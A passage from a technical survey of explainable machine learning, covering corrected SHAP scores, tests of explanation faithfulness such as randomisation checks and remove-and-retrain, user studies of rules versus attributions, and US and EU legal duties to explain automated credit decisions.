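*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces SHAP's fault to the function v(S) and keeps the Shapley formula that SHAP applies to it. The corrected version replaces SHAP's v(S), an expected output, with a function that is 1 if the actual values of the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise.

For the four-input classifier, ordinary SHAP gives v({a, b}) = 0.75, because three of the four inputs with a = 1 and b = 1 are positive. The corrected function gives 0, because a = 1 and b = 1 do not guarantee a positive classification. It gives 1 only to sets that contain a, b and d, so each of these features scores ⅓ and c scores 0. Ordinary SHAP scores a, b and d at 0.29 each and c at −0.17. In the two-feature example, the corrected function gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. The college student's scores would no longer depend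 on how many activities arts students take up, as long as the number for students without honours is never 1.

The corrected score is always zero for irrelevant features and never zero for relevant ones. However, it depends only on whether features guarantee the class, so a feature gets no credit for raising the chance of the class from 1% to 99%. For numerical outputs, the user also has to choose how large a change counts as a different output, and this choice can decide which features are relevant.

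Other hybrids turn sufficient reasons into scores more directly. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) deals with database queries, where the counterpart of a sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that supports an answer. One of its measures divides one point equally among the facts in each set.

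These scores all give irrelevant features zero, but they disagree about the relevant ones. Take the class that is positive if x is on or if y and z are both on, with all three on. The sufficient reasons are {x} and {y, z}:

| Score | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, against uniformly random inputs | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Corrected SHAP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Formal feature attribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
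| One point per sufficient reason | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The automata paper describes formal feature attribution as unbiased, but here it rates x no higher than y, even though x is enough by itself and y is enough only with z. *Shapley Revisited* finds no conceptual reason to prefer its own sums to a Shapley value that accounts for overlap between sets, and recommends the sums because they are simpler to understand and compute. Respecting logical relevance therefore does not determine how to rank the relevant features.

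Computing any of these hybrids also requires knowing which sets of features are sufficient, and checking even one set is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool, nuSHAP, that approximates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it counts a set as sufficient if every input in a finite sample that matches the explained input on those features also has the same class.

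Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the highest ranks. The overlap averaged 0.84 on the iris data, between 0.05 and 0.7 on the other tabular datasets, and 0 on the digits. The two tools rank features differently, but we can't tell from this comparison which ranking is better, because the tools define importance differently. The sampling may add to the gap on images. If no other image in the sample shares a group of pixel values, nuSHAP counts that group as sufficient, even though images outside the sample might share those values and belong to another class.

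## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

When SHAP and nuSHAP disagree, comparing their scores can't settle which is right, so one has to compare each explanation with the network. Nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so every test checks for a result that a faithful explanation should produce. For rules, the usual check is fidelity.

### What a fidelity score leaves out

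Take the rule "if a and b, then positive, otherwise negative" as a description of the four-input classifier. Its fidelity depends on which inputs the tester uses:

| Inputs tested | Fidelity of the rule | Fidelity of "always negative" |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 81% | 69% |
| Only those with d off | 75% | 50% |
| Only those with d on | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The rule gets its highest score on the inputs with d on, where it does no better than a rule that ignores the inputs altogether. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the majority-class rate, which is the share of the tested inputs that fall into the network's most common class. If a network flags 2% of patients, "never flag anyone" has 98% fidelity. One correction divides the gain over the majority rate by the largest gain possible:

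(fidelity − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

This gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0 for the three rows.

Even a high corrected score can belong to a rule that names the wrong feature. Suppose a network refuses a loan to everyone who has missed payments and ignores everything else. The bank usually sends a warning letter after a missed payment, so the two features nearly always occur together among 1,000 applicants:

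| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 300 | 6 |
| No missed payments | 4 | 690 |

The surrogate "refuse if there is a letter" agrees with the network on 990 applicants. Its fidelity is 99%, the majority rate is 69.4%, and the corrected score is 0.97. But the network does not use letters. Testing more applicants from the same population would not reveal the mistake, but deleting the letter from all 304 files that contain one would, because the surrogate would change its decision on all 304 and the network would change none.

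### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used this gap between outputs and reasons to argue against post-hoc explanations, which are separate models built to explain a finished black box. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would equal it, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong for a tenth of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

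Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call a model like ProPublica's a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

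Rudin instead recommends using models that people can read. She argues that these are not necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model applies only to explanations of the whole model. A sufficient reason covers one decision and is far smaller than the network, yet a verifier can prove it true. The computation this proof requires is a serious obstacle for large networks. A user can also check whether a surrogate assigns a particular case to the same class as the network by running both on it. As the letters show, this check doesn't establish whether they do so for the same reason.

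The claim about accuracy is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. On images of digits, Frosst and Hinton's soft trees were more than two percentage points less accurate than the network they learned from. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some forms of it into a model without losing accuracy. A refused applicant also can't replace a lender's proprietary model, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve that problem.

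The replies don't refute her central point that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Where a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to use a black box with a surrogate.

### Randomising the network

Rudin also objected that saliency maps can look almost the same for every class. In her example, the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky is nearly identical to the evidence that it shows a flute. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned a similar worry into a test. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Their main version has four steps:

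1. Compute the map for an image from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random ones, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A second version trains the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

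Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even in a random network's map.

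*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later confirmed part of this, finding that the explanations from every method that left backpropagation unmodified, including DeepLIFT, changed under randomisation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method's result on the test depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

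Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two deeper objections. The first concerns the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two maps are. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the index is near zero too. A method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

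The second objection is that some maps ought to stay similar. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after the top layers are randomised. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry information past the random weights. Binder and colleagues found that, in one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. They also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image, whereas randomisation tests ranked them the other way round.

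Recent results support the caution about similarity measures. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. The new maps were almost identical to the old ones by cosine similarity (0.963, where 1 means the same direction). But the old and new rankings of image patches were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about the level expected by chance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes relevance takes back through the network instead of the final maps. This distinguished trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked alike.

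Researchers have since applied the same randomisation check to sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into meaningful features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common quality measures did not always distinguish the features of a trained transformer from those of a random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Randomisation is useful for catching methods that ignore the network, but passing the check is only weak evidence that a method is faithful.

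### Removing the top-ranked inputs

A more direct test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall partly for that reason. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the average colour. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

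Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better ranking.

They repeated the training five times for each setting, on three collections of photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Averaging the maps of noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

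Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They ranked the informative features last, the worst possible ranking. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until they began removing informative features.

A retrained network may use different features from the original, which is also a weakness of the exact version of the 1995 saliency map. In the loan example, suppose that missed payments determine the correct decision. A network retrained without them relies on letters and is still 99% accurate. ROAR would therefore rate missed payments as unimportant, although the original network used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is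 gone, so they test several levels of removal.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, results updated in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found another flaw by blurring the maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about the network. But it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, apparently because it causes pixels to be removed in solid patches. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing a single random rectangle of the same total size.

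This casts doubt on the two variants that won the original benchmark, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. The other methods' poor results are also weaker evidence against them than they first appeared, since a scattered ranking is at a disadvantage however well it reflects the network.

Another solution is to train the network to handle missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and requires those interventions to be of a kind used in training. Removing inputs then tests the original network on the kind of data it was trained on. This method requires control over training, so it can't be used on a network already in use.

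### Planting the right answer

Researchers who construct their own data can decide which inputs matter. Olden and colleagues did this for ecological models in 2004, and later image benchmarks use the same approach. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two small artificial lesions to half of their images and trained networks to detect them. The backgrounds were either smooth random noise or slices of real brain scans. The networks were 98% accurate on the noise and 94% accurate on the brain scans, so they had learned something about the lesions.

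The eight saliency methods gave very different maps. Plain gradients did fairly well on both backgrounds, brain scans and noise. One form of relevance propagation did well on brain scans but less well on noise, so a ranking of methods from one kind of image may not hold for another. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. Some methods, including plain gradients, also marked lesions in images that had none.

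In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions can show that a network relies on a watermark. They used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, and made three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark was no help in predicting the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set did use the watermark, as a standard score for how well they separated cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

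If attributions reflected this, the watermark should have received much more importance in the networks for which it had been informative during training than in the others. With integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and three other methods, it received hardly any more. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, but whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. An edge detector gave similar maps.

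Two details weaken this result. Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores, which discards the signs that had determined the outcome for integrated gradients in the randomisation test. Also, a network trained without watermarks can still respond to one. The score of the networks from the third set fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had watermarks, so those watermarks deserved some importance. Even so, a highlighted watermark on the map isn't enough to conclude that the network learned to rely on it.

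When the answer is planted, the correct explanation also depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best network computes x₁ − x₂. By itself, x₂ reveals nothing about the class, but the network uses it to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on images with suppressor pixels and counts importance assigned outside the planted shape as an error. That is reasonable for someone looking for signs of a disease, but a score of zero for x₂ would mislead someone who wants to know what the network computes.

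The benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on busy backgrounds that don't predict the class. This design is meant to avoid a mismatch between the features that predict the class in the data and those the network uses. A network trained on such images gains little from using the background, but it is still an assumption that the network learned to ignore it.

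### When methods and tests disagree

It is easy to check whether several attribution methods agree, but they can agree only because they share the same mathematics, as they did for the saturated classifier. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, because sensitivities and contributions measure different things.

Scores can also differ because the networks differ. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining and rank every pair of features. Suppose that one model relies more on missed payments and another, equally good, relies more on letters. A ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over at least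 25 models made rankings stable, with ties between interchangeable features.

The tests of faithfulness conflict as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three popular ones:

- **Infidelity** uses the scores to predict how the output will change when inputs change, and averages the squared error. Lower is better.
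- **Sufficiency** keeps only the features that the explanation selects, and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes those features and keeps the rest. A larger fall is better.

They proved that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, let the output be 1 if w and x are both on, or if y and z are both on, and 0 otherwise. All four are on, and each explanation may select two features:

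| Explanation | Fall when only these remain | Fall when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| w and x | 0 | 0 |
| w and y | 1 | 1 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, because w and x are enough to produce the output. The second scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing w and y breaks both routes to the output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice of test. In the United States, for instance, a lender must state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit, but Shanklin and colleagues find that this rule settles only some of the choices.

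Faithfulness measures do not always agree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found moderate correlations between some measures, but two were unrelated to any of the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy, also warns that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that methods such as integrated gradients pass by construction.

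Direct intervention gives more modest results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' attribution scores. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had correlations of between 0.26 and 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not significantly predict its direction.

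### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a large class of attributions. The theorem concerns a practical question about the model near one input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. It makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference from the baseline.
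- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

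A network with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling, after reaching 1.5 at x = 0.5. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which function produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any score.

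They state the result in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. For every such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already achieves equality. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0.

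The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on g. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

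Under the theorem, the scores can still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline. Complete and linear methods reveal the local behaviour of linear models. For a small enough change in a differentiable model, the gradient also reveals local behaviour, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

For larger changes, a user can query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, and the question is whether a change of up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability at least

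1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but someone can alter an input or a model so that the explanation changes while the decision stays the same.

### Tests that work for both rules and attributions

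*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, regrets that researchers rarely adapt a measure from one type of explanation to another. Several of the tests carry over easily:

| Test | Applied to rules | Applied to attributions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's outputs | Fidelity | Infidelity | Depends on the inputs chosen |
| Keep or remove the named features | Check whether the class is guaranteed | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Can create unnatural inputs |
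| Randomise the network | Extract the rules again | Compute the scores again | Noise can pass |
| Plant the answer in the data | Compare the rules with the true rule | Compare the scores with the true features | The network may have learned something else |
| Repeat the procedure | Compare the rules | Compare the rankings | A wrong explanation can be stable |

Randomisation tests reveal little about whether pedagogical rules are faithful. A method that learns from the network's answers will produce new rules when those answers change, so it passes almost automatically, as the misleading rule about letters would. Tests with planted answers are more informative, and NeuroRule passed one when it recovered the definition behind its artificial data. For either family, however, a failure may come from the network rather than the explanation method.

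Keeping or changing the features named in the explanation is the most useful of these tests, because it shows how the original network responds to those features. If the explanation is a rule, a verifier can sometimes prove the result. If it is an attribution, the tester must first decide what effect a score is supposed to predict, and should change features together as well as one at a time. The quality of the test depends on the altered inputs, but it is easy to run for the refused loan applicant. The tester deletes the letter, keeps the missed payments, and checks whether the network still refuses the loan.

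## Do rules and attributions help the people who use them?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. Most experiments have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers or make better decisions, rather than contest a decision or learn about the data.

### Predicting the model's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The main test had four steps:

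1. Study 16 examples together with the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's class for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the classes of the new cases again.

In a second test, participants predicted the model's class for an altered version of an input. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so guessing the true class was no help. The table combines both tests and gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

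| | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME (scores) | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Change with Anchors (rules) | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant. Its lead over Anchors could be due to chance, because the gap is about 6 points with a margin of error of about 12. Hase and Bansal also tried three other methods and reported 20 comparisons in all. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the improvement in the second round may also have come from practice.

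The explanations contained more information than people got out of them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to predict the model's output from the same kinds of explanation. With 16 examples, it was 94.2% accurate with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The human participants had averaged about 82%, 76% and 71% in the same three conditions. Their figures include the altered inputs and the algorithm's don't, so only the ranking is strictly comparable. With 100 examples and LIME, the algorithm made no mistakes.

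More faithful explanations may not close this gap. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that resembled feature attributions, and the researchers varied how many of the explanations were correct. Participants did worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even when all the explanations were correct, only some participants predicted well above chance.

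### Are short rules easier to use?

The early papers on rule extraction mostly counted rules and conditions and assumed that fewer were easier to understand. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested people instead, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Inexperienced users answered questions using decision trees, if-then rules, oblique rules or decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid. Users did significantly better with the tables on accuracy, speed and confidence, and also found them the easiest to use. Since a table can hold the same logic as a list of rules, how easy a model is to understand depends on its layout as well as its length.

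A few long rules are harder to understand than many short ones of the same total size, and people struggle with rules that contradict what they already know. *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation* concludes from user studies that measures of comprehensibility based only on a model's size are too simple.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of rules with scores. The study's 340 participants, recruited online, predicted how a small multilayer perceptron would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. Some saw a decision tree, some the weights of a linear model, and some a mixture of the two. Each of these surrogates matched the network on 90% of cases. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

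For mushrooms, people who could see the tree were 78.7% accurate, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The researchers suggest that the tree did better partly because the mushroom data were less linear. When they hid the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wine, people who had to remember the weights were more accurate than people who had to remember the tree (72.3% against 63.9%).

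So rules were easier to use on one dataset and harder to remember on both. Even with the rules visible, people reached only 78.7% accuracy for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, although following the tree perfectly would have given 90% and no case required more than three tests. People did not do significantly better with trees that had at most two tests per case than with trees that had three, which is further evidence against judging rules by their number of conditions, at least for trees this small.

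These results may also make both formats look more helpful than they are. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, almost half of those they screened, for failing a short comprehension check. Many people who receive explanations in practice would presumably fail it too.

People tend to like rules. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants rated rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but their average ratings were only 0.14 and 0.22 points higher, respectively, than those for feature importance. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, and eight called feature scores helpful. But Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped.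 Their participants gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods that brought no clear improvement.

### Catching errors and deciding better

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. One plausible reason is that a rule looks complete, and a user such as a loan officer sees no sign in it that the case might be unusual.

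Feature scores may do a little better here. *The Role of Explanation Styles* found some evidence that feature scores made people agree less often with an inaccurate model. But less agreement is only useful if people reject the wrong predictions and still accept the right ones. None of the three kinds of explanation in that experiment changed how confident people were in their decisions.

The broadest evidence on decisions comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with AI. It separates two kinds of benefit, human augmentation and synergy. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, a model 85%, and the two together 80%. This is human augmentation because the doctor improves by 10 percentage points, but it is not synergy because the model is more accurate alone.

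Across the studies, people improved with AI, but there was no synergy on average. The improvement was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is encouraging, but it compares different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks and models. The improvement was also larger when the AI alone was better than the human alone. People can then improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, so a persuasive explanation could raise their accuracy without helping them spot errors.

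*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much people could gain from using explanations well by reanalysing two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. Used ideally, the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, over seeing only the AI's prediction, mostly by helping people use information in the text itself. In the deception experiment, all three types of explanation actually improved people's decisions.

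### Two cases from medicine

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was among the most accurate. A rule-learning program, trained on the same kind of records, produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Rich Caruana, who trained the network, has explained that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment improved their chances. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

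The rule let doctors recognise the problem at once, which a table of weights would not have done. But it came from the data rather than the network, so it was only a warning about what the network might have learned. The team decided not to use the network on patients because it could have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Attributions can expose a similar problem in radiology. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identifies the equipment. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without being a sign of it. A map that highlights the word gives a radiologist good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the word, as the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed. Covering the word and running the network again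 is a better test.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how this applies to complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022):

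- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any principal reason.
- It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The CFPB added that a lender may not use a model so complex that it can't give accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them.

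The CFPB withdrew this guidance, Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03, in May 2025. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

Attributions suit this duty best, since the lender needs a short list of the factors that mattered most. The difficulty is the baseline. Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the applicant's debts, both in thousands, and it approves scores above 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 10. Compare her with two approved applicants, who both score 22:

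| Baseline applicant | Points lost through income | Points lost through debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debts 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Income 34, debts 6 | 4 | 8 |

Her principal reason is income in the first comparison and debts in the second. Both accurately describe the same model, so a lender should choose its baseline in advance and apply it to everyone.

Rules carry different risks. In the earlier loan example, the surrogate "refuse if there is a letter" had 99% fidelity to the network, but a lender that gave the letter as its reason would be naming a factor the network never used. A proven sufficient reason avoids that mistake but can omit other grounds for refusal. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has missed payments, and also anyone with both a low income and high debts. For an applicant with all three problems, "missed payments" is a sufficient reason. If she catches up on her payments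 and reapplies, the network will still refuse her because of her low income and high debts.

Rules work much better when the lender uses them to make the decision. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* reviews methods that extract rules from support vector machines, which are also opaque, while keeping as much of their accuracy as possible. If the lender scores applicants with the extracted rules, it can cite those rules as its actual reasons.

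### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

The main EU duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what this right means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

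The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

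The suggestion about different data is a reason to use explanations with thresholds. In the credit example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an income above 40,000, or with debts below 5,000. The attributions in the table don't contain those numbers. A rule might, but an applicant who avoids one condition of a rule that guarantees refusal may still be refused, as the applicant with missed payments found. The lender should therefore find the thresholds by running the model itself on altered applications.

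The company using the network should also work out which change would alter the network's answer, rather than leave this to the customer. Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change one feature so that the network would change its answer. In the wine task, only 26.8% of attempts succeeded among people given a tree, and 43.6% among those given weights.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling helps people contest decisions. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls it a "pyrrhic victory" because it excludes detailed technical information and sets up a burdensome procedure for trade secrets. This seriously limits anyone who suspects an explanation is wrong, since most tests of faithfulness need access to the model. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026) argues that the Court left open what counts as meaningful. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under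 AI decision making* (2026), wants the EU to write clear guidelines.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can also ask for an explanation if an organisation used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision with the help of a model's score.

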